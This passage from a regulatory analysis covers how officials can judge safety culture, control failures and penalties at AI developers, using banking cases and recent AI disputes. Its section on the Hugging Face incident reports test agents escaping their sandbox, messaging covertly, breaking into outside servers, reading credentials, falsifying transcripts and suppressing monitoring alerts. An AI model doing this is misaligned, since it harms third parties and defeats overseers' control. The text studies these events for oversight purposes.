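- **Incentives:** whether pay and promotion reward careful work or only sales and speed.

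Observing a board reveals little about the people several levels below it, so the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, also surveys staff. Employees state how far they agree with statements about their leaders, their workload and what happens when they report a problem. Differences between groups can reveal more than the average. At Commonwealth Bank, 95 per cent of executive general managers, who had the most influence over the reporting system, were confident that they would be protected if they reported misconduct confidentially, but only 68 per cent of middle managers were.

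When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges a company's culture, it starts with faults in the plant. It paid more attention to culture after the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant, which the owner's own analysis blamed on management's focus on production. When inspectors find a significant fault, such as a valve in the wrong position, they give the finding a code for the habit that contributed most. If the same code keeps appearing at one plant, the NRC presses the owner to deal with the habit. If a plant's performance has declined badly, the owner must arrange an independent assessment of safety culture, which NRC staff check through their own interviews and focus groups. The NRC's 2011 policy statement on safety culture sets out expectations but is not an enforceable rule. Inspectors cite the owner for the fault and use the code to decide where to look next.

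### The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution, had made high profits for years, but it had also charged customers for financial advice they did not receive, mis-sold credit card insurance and used an outdated definition of a heart attack in its insurance policies. In August 2017 AUSTRAC, the country's anti-money-laundering agency, took the bank to court. APRA announced an inquiry into its governance, accountability and culture later that month, and appointed a panel of three, one of whom had chaired APRA until 2014.

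The panel had about six months. It concentrated on the previous five years and on non-financial risks, such as failed systems and breaches of the law. Its team, drawn from APRA and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, interviewed more than 90 current and former directors and staff, held 11 focus groups with around 110 randomly chosen managers, and reviewed more than 10,000 documents. It also sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 employees, and about 6,000 replied. The team analysed the chief executive's weekly emails to staff too, which rarely stressed risk management.

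Laker and colleagues concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". They described a complacent bank that reacted late to problems, learned little from its mistakes and valued consensus so highly that people did not challenge each other enough. They contrasted its "chronic ease" with the "chronic unease" that industries such as aviation and nuclear power try to maintain.

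The bank's records support such phrases. The bank had successfully encouraged staff to speak up, and they logged 24 per cent more problems in 2016. But the average time to resolve the more serious problems found by auditors rose from 200 to 275 days over three years. In the first half of 2016, business units closed 12 per cent of audit issues without fully dealing with the risk. In December 2014, internal auditors checked five weaknesses in the bank's controls against money laundering and found that staff had closed four without fully fixing them.

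Managers in one business unit learned of gaps in their controls in December 2011 but did not act until APRA required it a year later. They started a project to fix the gaps in 2013 and ended it in January 2015, although internal auditors had reported too little evidence to close some of the issues. They resumed work only after the auditors issued their worst rating that October. The bank did not confirm that it had closed the gaps until March 2018.

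Pay did little to change this. In 2015/16 the bank cut the bonuses of 281 staff for poor risk management, but 207 of those cuts were 10 per cent or less. More than 90 per cent of survey respondents said their risk responsibilities were clear, but far fewer agreed that senior leaders meant what they said.

On 1 May 2018, APRA (2018) published the report and added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. The bank had to hold the extra capital until it satisfied APRA, but it did not pay the money to anyone. The bank also gave a formal undertaking to carry out the panel's 35 recommendations. Commonwealth Bank (2018) agreed to name the executives responsible for each action and to appoint an independent reviewer, approved by APRA, who would report every three months.

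APRA halved the requirement in November 2020 and removed the rest in September 2022, after checking that the changes would last (APRA, 2022). According to Commonwealth Bank (2022), the release of the final A$500 million raised its main capital ratio by 0.15 percentage points. The financial burden was therefore modest for such a large bank, although the publicity and four years of scrutiny probably added to the pressure.

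FX News Group's *Australian regulator removes NAB's operational risk capital add-on* reports that APRA also asked 36 large banks, insurers and pension trustees to assess themselves. After National Australia Bank's self-assessment revealed weaknesses, APRA raised its capital requirement too, by A$500 million. Other companies may have learned from this to write more flattering self-assessments.

The panel already knew that Commonwealth Bank had failed, which makes it hard to tell how far its cultural findings explain the failures. People who know that a company has failed can find fault with almost any trait. For example, the panel criticised the bank for being too collegial, but senior staff also remembered an earlier, "very combative" culture as a problem. If the bank had stayed combative, a panel might have blamed that for the scandals.

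APRA's warning to the bank did not depend on hindsight. In December 2015 it told the bank that its system was failing to identify, escalate and address significant operational risks. The bank disputed this broader conclusion. AUSTRAC sued 20 months later. Many of the breaches AUSTRAC alleged had already happened by the time of APRA's review, so APRA had diagnosed an existing weakness more than it had predicted a new one. But it based that diagnosis on how the bank handled known problems, before the worst of them became public.

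### Whether culture measures predict anything

The best direct evidence comes from nuclear power. In *Exploring the Relationship between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (2014), Morrow, Koves and Barnes used survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 sites. Sites with better survey scores tended to do better on several measures of safety performance from around the same time. The evidence about later performance was weaker.

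That is encouraging, but it doesn't show which causes which. A good culture may prevent faults, or staff at a plant with few faults may think better of their managers. The sample was also small, because the comparison was between 63 sites, however many people answered at each. With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is just large enough to be statistically significant, but it would account for only about 6 per cent of the variation between sites. A regulator could not use a relationship that weak to judge any single plant.

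In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal tested whether a workplace culture could itself make people less honest. They randomly assigned 128 employees of a large international bank to answer questions about either their jobs or their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which side could earn them about $20 a toss. The leisure group reported winning 51.6 per cent of tosses, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, while the jobs group reported winning 58.2 per cent. On average, the jobs group must have reported about one losing toss in six as a win.

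*Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) extended the experiment to 1,282 people in five groups, including bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, but found that reminding bankers of their work had no significant effect on their honesty. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks willing to let researchers test their employees' honesty may differ from banks that refuse. Both results could be right if some banks have dishonest cultures and others do not. In that case, a regulator cannot infer a company's culture from its industry's reputation, and it learns least from companies that volunteer for assessment.

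There is even less evidence that supervising culture prevents failures. An independent consultancy found that directors and experts generally thought well of DNB's programme. Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019) interviewed officials, bankers and others for *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* and also found a generally positive response. But they concluded that the programme's tangible effect was unproven and that its reception might depend on Dutch business culture. DNB's *From reflex to reflection* reports that behaviour at banks has since improved, but DNB was assessing its own field, and other reforms took place in the same years.

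No published study shows that culture scores predict which controls will fail at AI developers. Even a fairly good measure would often mislead. Suppose one developer in five neglects its controls, and a survey gives a poor score to 60 per cent of the neglectful developers and 30 per cent of the careful ones. Of 100 developers, 12 neglectful ones and 24 careful ones would score poorly, so a developer with a poor score would have a one-in-three chance of being neglectful. A regulator would have good reason to investigate that developer further, but weak grounds for penalising it.

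### Three questions about who can say no

An official can avoid some of these problems by asking how a company makes particular decisions instead of trying to score its culture as a whole. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the company have the power to refuse, and who is answerable when a decision goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
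3. What will the company do once AI systems produce new ones more quickly than people can review them?

They want each answer to contain a named decision-maker, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has done neither should say so. D could meet this standard by naming the executive who has been able to halt any release since 1 March, reporting that staff challenged 14 of last year's 40 major decisions and changed five, and admitting that nobody has yet used or tested the stop. Writing that safety is everyone's responsibility would not meet it.

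The first question is the most useful for judging culture, because an official can check the answer against past decisions. The second is partly about the law and the company's contracts, such as the terms Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed with their embedded evaluators. For the third, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each model took to build and how long its independent review took. They do not treat the comparison as a measure of safety, since a short review can be better than a long one. They are more concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before dealing with what reviewers found in the last.

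The questions are a proposal, and no study has tested whether developers with better answers have safer models. Rosenbacke and colleagues support them with ideas from other industries and from theories of organisations, but acknowledge that none of these theories establishes that the measures will work. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

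### Evidence to seek at Developer D

The six indicators below combine the three questions with lessons from banking. They have not been tested as a set. Each could have innocent explanations, which officials should look for before drawing a conclusion.

| What to find out | Evidence to seek | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | Written authority; a past stop or a rehearsal | The head of safety can only advise | The chief executive has always followed the advice |
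| Whether challenges change decisions | Drafts from before and after each challenge | No decision changed in a year | Teams settled disputes before the formal meeting |
| How managers override warnings | The warning, the reasons and the date of each | Managers wrote the reasons after the release | They gave the reasons at the time, in a meeting |
| How much time testers get | Planned and actual testing days for each release | Testing shrinks whenever training runs late | Testers started early on an unfinished version |
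| What pay rewards | Bonus terms for executives and product teams | A large bonus depends on the launch date | The date already allows for safety delays |
| What happens to dissenters | Pay, promotion and departures after an objection | Objectors do worse than similar colleagues | They left for better jobs |

A job description is weak evidence of who can stop a release, because nobody knows whether a company would honor a power that no one has used yet while it is racing a competitor. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence because it shows the company could stop a release it had already planned. An official would still ask who made the decision, and whether the head of safety could have made it over the chief executive's objection.

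Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. Frequent stops may reflect either alert supervision or poor work earlier on. But managers can also manipulate the count of changed decisions. D's managers could plan a five-day test, propose two days, let staff "win" an extension to five and report a successful challenge. An official should therefore read a few of the cases and ask the challengers whether they got what they wanted.

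The dates on D's records matter as much as the reasons. Suppose an engineer warned on 3 May that the filter stayed off after maintenance, D released the model on 10 May, and a manager recorded on 2 June that the risk was acceptable. The manager's reasons may be sound, but they could not have influenced the release. The same entry written on 9 May would at least show that somebody had considered the warning before the release.

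Testing time is easy to measure and hard to disguise. Suppose D plans 30 days of testing, but training finishes 18 days late and the launch date does not move, leaving 12 days for testing. One such case may be bad luck. If the same thing happened in each of the last four releases, D's managers were cutting testing time to make up for delays elsewhere.

Officials should check that incentives exist and compare their size. An executive at D might earn a $2 million bonus for launching on time and lose $200,000 of it after a serious control failure. The bonus is then ten times the penalty, and the penalty is also less certain. If the $30 million improvement delayed the launch past its planned date, this executive would lose the whole bonus.

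Officials should compare what happens to dissenters with what happens to other staff. Suppose 12 people at D objected to a release in writing and five of them left within a year, when the company normally loses 10 per cent of its staff annually. If objectors were no more likely to leave than anyone else, five or more departures would happen by chance less than once in 200 times. This would not establish retaliation, because people who object may already be unhappy or have better offers. Officials should therefore interview those who left and compare the pay of those who stayed with that of similar colleagues. Open disagreement can be a good sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent and stayed at the company. His case suggests that a senior employee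 there can voice alarming views, but it does not show that such views change decisions or that a junior colleague would be equally safe.

### Subjectivity, staged answers and officials running the firm

Two officials could watch the same meeting at D and disagree about whether a quick decision showed trust or fear. Regulators can reduce this problem by writing down in advance what they will look for, having two people record their observations separately and reporting how often the two agreed. They should also keep observations apart from interpretations. For example, an official might record that the head of safety spoke for one minute in a 90-minute meeting, which D can check. If the official concludes from this that D marginalises safety, D should have a chance to answer, perhaps by showing that the board had discussed the filter for three hours the day before.

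Once D's managers know the six indicators, they can also coach staff for interviews and have somebody play the sceptic whenever an official attends. Even uncoached employees may give misleading survey answers because they doubt that the survey is anonymous or want to protect the company. Records made before anyone expected an inquiry are harder to stage, which is why the closure dates at Commonwealth Bank were better evidence than executives' statements about their values. Officials can also use their powers to choose whom to interview and which documents to read. After a few years, however, D's staff may write every document with an official in mind, which would make the records less useful as evidence.

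A more fundamental worry is that officials will end up running the company. DNB faced this criticism when it started assessing culture, and some colleagues asked whether it was doing consultants' work. Its assessments have contributed to the dismissal of some board members. Supervisors have no special knowledge of how to lead an AI laboratory, and if they prescribe a management style that fails, the company can blame them. Even DNB's chair of supervision, Steven Maijoor, says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that he is careful not to focus too much on culture, because "ultimately, this is about behaviors".

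The best answer is to limit what officials may demand. They can require D to answer every serious warning about the filter in writing before a release, and leave D to decide how its teams meet, argue and choose their leaders. This is much like an outcome-based duty on engineering, which sets the result and lets the developer choose the method. It does not remove the problem entirely, because requiring written answers will also change how people work. Some engineers may raise fewer concerns if each one creates paperwork.

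### When culture can support a finding

Evidence about culture can support a finding against D if it describes specific events, concerns the control in dispute and comes from at least two independent sources. Suppose an engineer warned by email that customers' filters stayed off after maintenance, the minutes show that a manager postponed the repair twice to protect the launch date, and the log shows that three customers then went without a filter. D could not then call the three cases isolated slips, because a manager knew the cause and left it unfixed. Whether the manager is personally liable is a separate question.

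Officials should use survey scores, their impressions of meetings and a company's reputation for haste only to decide what to investigate further. If just 55 per cent of D's safety staff say they can object without harming their careers, officials should interview the filter team, read the overridden warnings and test the controls the team maintains. If they find no problems, they should not hold the score against D. An open and careful culture might justify less frequent inspections, but it could not excuse the failure of all D's controls to stop the coded wording.

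D's refusal to make the $30 million improvement could be evidence of a poor culture, depending on how D handled the proposal. If D's records show that the engineers made their case, the chief executive answered it before the release and nobody suffered for disagreeing, the refusal may still have been wrong, but it is not evidence of a poor culture. If managers deleted the proposal from the agenda and cut the bonus of the engineer who wrote it, officials would have good evidence that D does not properly consider improvements to its controls. They would still need technical evidence to show that the filter was too weak.

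## Deciding whether the duty was breached

The officials examining Developer D now have a graded judgement on its filter and a file of dated emails, minutes and logs. To decide whether D broke the law, they should answer five questions in order:

1. What did the duty require on the date in question?
2. What did the company know then, and what should it have known?
3. Which controls had it designed, which were in place, and which worked?
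4. What better option was available?
5. How serious was the shortfall?

An official who decides what the duty required before examining a harmful event is less likely to assume that the law required whatever would have prevented it.

### Working through the questions

Laws, codes and safety frameworks change often, so the file should contain the version in force on the relevant day. Good practice also changes. If researchers first published a defence in September, a developer was not careless for releasing a model without it in July.

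A company's knowledge is spread among its staff, so it can be hard to establish what the company knew. At D, an engineer knew that customers' filters stayed off after maintenance, but the executive who approved the release may not have. If the law counted only what the executive knew, D would benefit from its own poor communication. A statute can prevent this by providing that a company knows of a warning once it reaches anyone responsible for a control.

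Deciding what a company should have known is especially hard with AI. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on whether the danger was foreseeable and what precautions the owner took. They also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. On that view, a developer could defend itself against almost any charge by saying that nobody had predicted the particular failure.

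Whether a failure was foreseeable depends on how narrowly it is described. D could not have predicted the exact coded wording that got past its controls, but it could have predicted that people would try codes. If the description is as broad as "something may go wrong", every failure is foreseeable. A workable test is whether the company could have foreseen a kind of failure specific enough for a known control to address.

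Officials must also judge the controls as they were at the time of the alleged breach, since a filter that worked in August may have been off in July. An alternative control counts against D only if D could have used it then and it would have reduced the risk. The seriousness of a breach depends on how long the shortfall lasted, how many users it affected, how much harm it could have caused and whether anyone had warned D.

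Officials don't have to answer all five questions for every duty. Under an absolute duty, they can ignore what D knew and what else it could have done. If D's duty is to follow its own framework, they mainly compare its promises with its conduct. Under a duty of reasonable care, they must answer all five questions, as the table shows for two of D's failings.

| Question | Filters left switched off | $30 million improvement refused |
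|---|---|---|
| Duty | Reasonable care | Reasonable care |
| Knowledge | An engineer had warned by email | Engineers had proposed it |
| Controls | Well designed, but not in place for some customers | In place, but two teams found 14 ways past it |
| Better option | An alarm and a search of the log, both cheap | The improved filter, which stops 11 of the 14 attacks |
| Seriousness | About 200 log entries, if the sample is typical; no screening at all for those customers | Disputed, because nobody knows how far the risk would fall |
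| Likely finding | Breach | Open; the burden of proof may decide |

Officials can prove the case about the switched-off filters with the log and the email, without settling any scientific dispute. A regulator with few staff should start with that case.

### Proving weak controls when nobody was hurt

A company breaches a systems-and-controls duty by having inadequate controls, whether or not harm follows. Financial regulators bring such cases regularly. In 2024 the FCA fined Starling, a British online bank, £28.96 million. In January 2023 the bank had discovered that, since 2017, its automated screening system had compared customers' names with only a fraction of the official list of people under financial sanctions. Its own review then found wider weaknesses in its sanctions controls.

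The FCA's final notice, which sets out its findings and the penalty, also covers Starling's breach of a 2021 agreement not to open accounts for new high-risk customers while it improved its controls against financial crime. Starling opened more than 54,000 accounts for 49,000 such customers. The FCA could prove this breach by counting accounts. For the faulty screening, it had to judge whether the control was adequate, but this was easy because nobody could defend checking only part of the sanctions list. The FCA did not have to show that a sanctioned person had moved money through the bank.

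The case is a good precedent for D's switched-off filters. It helps less against a filter that screens every request but still misses clever attacks, because experts can reasonably disagree about how many misses are too many.

*ASIC v RI Advice* (2022), a Federal Court case brought by Australia's financial markets regulator, deals more directly with that difficulty. RI Advice held the licence for a network of financial advice firms, which suffered nine cyber incidents between June 2014 and May 2020. In one of them, an intruder had access to a server for months before anyone noticed. Later inquiries found out-of-date antivirus software, unfiltered email, missing backups and shared passwords. RI Advice had begun to improve security across the network but took too long.

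The court declared that RI Advice had breached its licence duties, including the duty to have adequate risk management systems. The declared breach ran from May 2018 to August 2021, starting after the earliest incident. Justice Helen Rofe wrote that "it is not possible to reduce cybersecurity risk to zero", although good controls can reduce it to an acceptable level. She added that a court should judge adequacy by the standards of a person qualified in the field, probably with expert evidence, rather than by public expectations.

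RI Advice had to pay A$750,000 towards the regulator's costs and hire an outside expert to identify further measures, but it received no fine. It had agreed to the declarations before trial, so the judge did not have to choose between rival experts. A frontier developer would probably fight harder. AI experts also have few long-established practices to compare a company with, unlike cybersecurity experts.

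### Why harm does not prove that controls were inadequate

Imagine 1,000 developers, 200 of whom neglect their controls while 800 are careful. In a given year, 5 per cent of the neglectful developers and 1 per cent of the careful ones have a serious incident. That makes ten incidents at neglectful developers and eight at careful ones. An official who treated every incident as proof of neglect would be wrong in 8 cases out of 18. An incident is still a good reason to investigate, because it raises the probability of neglect from 20 to 56 per cent.

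A regulator can investigate a harmful event and still base its finding on the firm's controls. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it, and $1.4 billion was sold before the trader cancelled the rest. When the FCA fined the firm in 2024, it identified faults that would have been weaknesses even if the trader had typed the correct figure. The system had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order, the trader could dismiss a warning without reading all of it, and staff were slow to escalate internal alerts.

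Knowing that harm occurred also distorts people's judgement of whether it was foreseeable, an error called hindsight bias. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked some people to advise a city on whether to pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent thought it should. They told others that the city had decided not to and that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of this group found the city negligent. A judge's instruction to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

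Expertise does not remove the problem. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one. This is strictly outcome bias, since the anaesthetists were judging how good a decision was, not how likely it was to fail, but an official judging D's release would be prone to the same bias.

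These are some of the larger effects. A 2004 analysis by Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is fairly modest but could still change the result of a close case.

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome does little, so a regulator should control what they see. It could give outside experts a file that ends on the day of D's decision, mixed with files from releases that went well, and ask what each company should have done. Experts would recognise a famous incident, so in that case the regulator can rely more on what people wrote beforehand, such as D's own risk estimates and records of the precautions competitors were already taking.

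Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise want reviewers to judge the decision by asking whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. They warn that judging surgeons by outcomes alone leads some to keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. Their test would protect a developer that made a reasonable decision and was unlucky. But a company can document a bad decision well, so officials still need to ask whether a better option was available.

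### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by failing to follow the framework, because it did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

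OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

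Most of this dispute is about what the duty required, because SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow a text that OpenAI wrote. If a developer's later explanation settled the meaning, the developer could escape almost any promise by reinterpreting it. But if officials punished every reading they disagreed with, developers would write vaguer promises. A sensible compromise is to hold the developer to what an informed reader would have understood before the release, and to apply any clarification only to later models. OpenAI could not then rely on a clarification that arrived with GPT-5.3-Codex, although its reading might still be right on the original wording. Internal messages showing that OpenAI's staff had read the sentence the same way months earlier would make its explanation much more convincing.

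Even on OpenAI's reading, someone must decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability, and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's judgement, but it does not prove the model crossed a threshold that nobody can measure precisely. If the attorney general had to prove autonomy, OpenAI would probably win on this point.

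OpenAI also had the better option of rewriting the sentence before the release, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. A court that found a breach might still consider it minor, because Nolan reports no harm from the missing safeguards.

The allegation remains unproven. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The office's November 2026 lawsuit arose from a different event, the attack on Hugging Face.

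### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have, so containment mattered more than usual. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. Many agents shared the same login for this service.

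The following dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training runs, before the hacking tests, reached the internet through the package service; an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the service to exchange notes | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July problems |
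| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents using the service to communicate and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The service crashed, and staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' logins and blocked the known flaws |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed; agents got back online through another flaw and rebuilt their message board | Let the tests continue |
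| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm led staff to the agents' activity | Stopped the tests, linked them to the attack and told Hugging Face |

After staff traced the 27 June alarm to a hacking test, OpenAI let such tests run for about three more weeks, apart from a short break in July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the tests resumed.

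OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software to monitor many of its large training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. According to OpenAI, its "currently deployed" monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This isn't strong evidence that a better option was available at the time, because OpenAI wrote it in late August, after using its knowledge of the attack to make the monitor better at spotting this sort of behaviour. A regulator should run the version that existed on 7 July on the same records. If that version also raised the alarm, OpenAI could no longer credibly argue that its monitor would have caught the attack only with hindsight.

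The company's two documents, both from 26 August, also describe the early warnings differently. The technical report says that with hindsight some signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have". In court, the second wording would be closer to an admission.

There is little independent evidence about the warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI set those dates. The May incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Their work is good evidence that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their tasks, but a regulator cannot use it to establish who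 at OpenAI knew what in May and June.

Agents also tampered with some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its automated graders and monitors receive. An official should compare the transcripts with records that the agents could not reach, such as network logs held by other companies.

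### The same attack under three duties

The findings below are analysis, not a legal ruling, and rest largely on OpenAI's own account. The three duties are illustrative, because no statute imposes all of them on frontier developers.

| Duty | What a regulator would have to prove | Likely finding | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence: follow your own framework | That OpenAI had promised specific containment or monitoring for internal tests and did not provide it | Uncertain | How specific the promises were |
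| Reasonable care | That a careful developer would have stopped the tests or added monitoring | Probably a breach | What staff knew, and whether the July monitor would have worked |
| Absolute outcome: keep agents inside their isolated environment during training and testing | That agents got out | Breach, by 26 May | Almost none |

Under an adherence duty, OpenAI's failure to contain its agents would matter only if it had promised to contain or monitor them. If it had promised to monitor all tests of dangerous abilities, the breach would be easy to prove, since OpenAI admits that the monitors did not run. California's SB 53 includes an incident-reporting duty, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody was injured, the harm was not catastrophic and the law excludes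 this kind of safety evaluation. Whether that exclusion applies is debatable, because OpenAI designed its test to make models hack assigned targets, not to make them escape.

Under a duty of reasonable care, OpenAI's best defence is that nobody had known about the software flaws that let the agents out, and that staff blocked the ones they discovered before restarting. A regulator should therefore concentrate on the decision to restart. By 7 July, people at the company had seen agents get online, communicate in secret and take over a shared service. A careful developer would have expected them to try again, even without knowing how. OpenAI could have delayed the tests or run them under its existing monitoring, and delaying an internal test by a few days would have done little harm compared with a break-in at another company. The case against OpenAI would be weaker if the monitoring could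 not have been ready in time and the tests were urgently needed for safety work.

OpenAI also argues that its rivals have the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have each disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures support the claim that containment is difficult, but they do not excuse ignoring a warning. A court can also find a whole industry careless, as one did with the tugboats that had no working radios.

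The shortfall would count as serious under either standard where seriousness matters. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where, according to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's prompt disclosure after 20 July and its later repairs count in its favour when a regulator chooses a penalty, but they do not change whether OpenAI took enough care before the attack.

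The absolute duty gives the quickest result, since a regulator could have found a breach more than six weeks before the attack, when no outsider had yet been badly harmed. But it would also put a developer in breach if its agent escaped once through an unknown flaw and staff stopped it within a minute. The developer might then test its models less, and the public would know less about what those models can do.

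### California's case against OpenAI

The lawsuit California filed on 16 November 2026 does not fit neatly under any of the three duties, though its reasoning is closest to reasonable care. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its heading. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of escape, and that it had assured the public such tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. If the state can prove that OpenAI gave this assurance, the missing monitors would support a claim of deception without any finding on how much care was reasonable.

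Attorney General Bonta also blames OpenAI's culture. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his statement that the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. To support this, the state would need evidence about particular decisions, such as why staff let the test continue on 27 June and who approved the restart. The state has been seeking information since at least 1 October, when it subpoenaed OpenAI. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling.

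Some of the state's evidence dates from after the attack. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The disclosure is relevant to whether the public is still in danger, and so to what a court should order now, but it does not show what OpenAI knew in July.

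The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it found out only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its own alarm started the investigation on 19 July, and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day about stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face then confirmed details that linked the two cases. The alarm records and the messages between the companies should show which account is right. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

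## Choosing penalties and corrective orders

California wants a court to fine OpenAI and order it to change how it works. According to the Associated Press, the state also wants the company to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky. Fines and lost profits make future shortcuts less attractive to OpenAI and its competitors, but only an order to change can repair a control that is still weak. A regulator dealing with Developer D's filter will usually need both a penalty and an order, and must decide how large the penalty should be and how soon to move from requests to orders.

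### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose D gains G by skimping on a control, and a regulator punishes it with probability p by imposing a penalty F. On average D loses p × F, so skimping pays unless

p × F > G, or F > G/p.

D saved $30 million by refusing the improvement to its filter. Suppose the earlier release also earned it $20 million, so that G is $50 million. The chance of punishment, p, is the chance that officials learn of the refusal multiplied by the chance that they can then prove a breach. If those chances are 40 and 50 per cent, p is 0.2 and the penalty must exceed $250 million.

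Taking away the profit would not be enough, because D would lose its $50 million only one time in five. The refusal would still be worth $40 million on average.

Under the formula, other measures can also reduce the fine needed. If a reversed burden of proof raised the chance of proving a breach from 50 to 75 per cent, p would be 0.3 and a penalty of about $167 million would be enough. If a regulator that caught D also made it pay for the $30 million improvement, the penalty would have to exceed $220 million instead of $250 million.

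### What the statutes allow

The American penalties are far below these figures. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million each. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* sets the same limits. New York and Illinois also charge $1,000, which D earns in less than two seconds, for each day a developer fails to file a disclosure statement.

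The EU's AI Act caps fines for model providers at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For D, with revenue of $20 billion, the cap would be $600 million.

| Law | Maximum penalty for D | Average loss if p = 0.2 | Enough to outweigh a $50 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $200,000 | No |
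| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $200,000, then $600,000 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $200,000, then $600,000 | No |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $120 million | Yes, if the fine is near the maximum |

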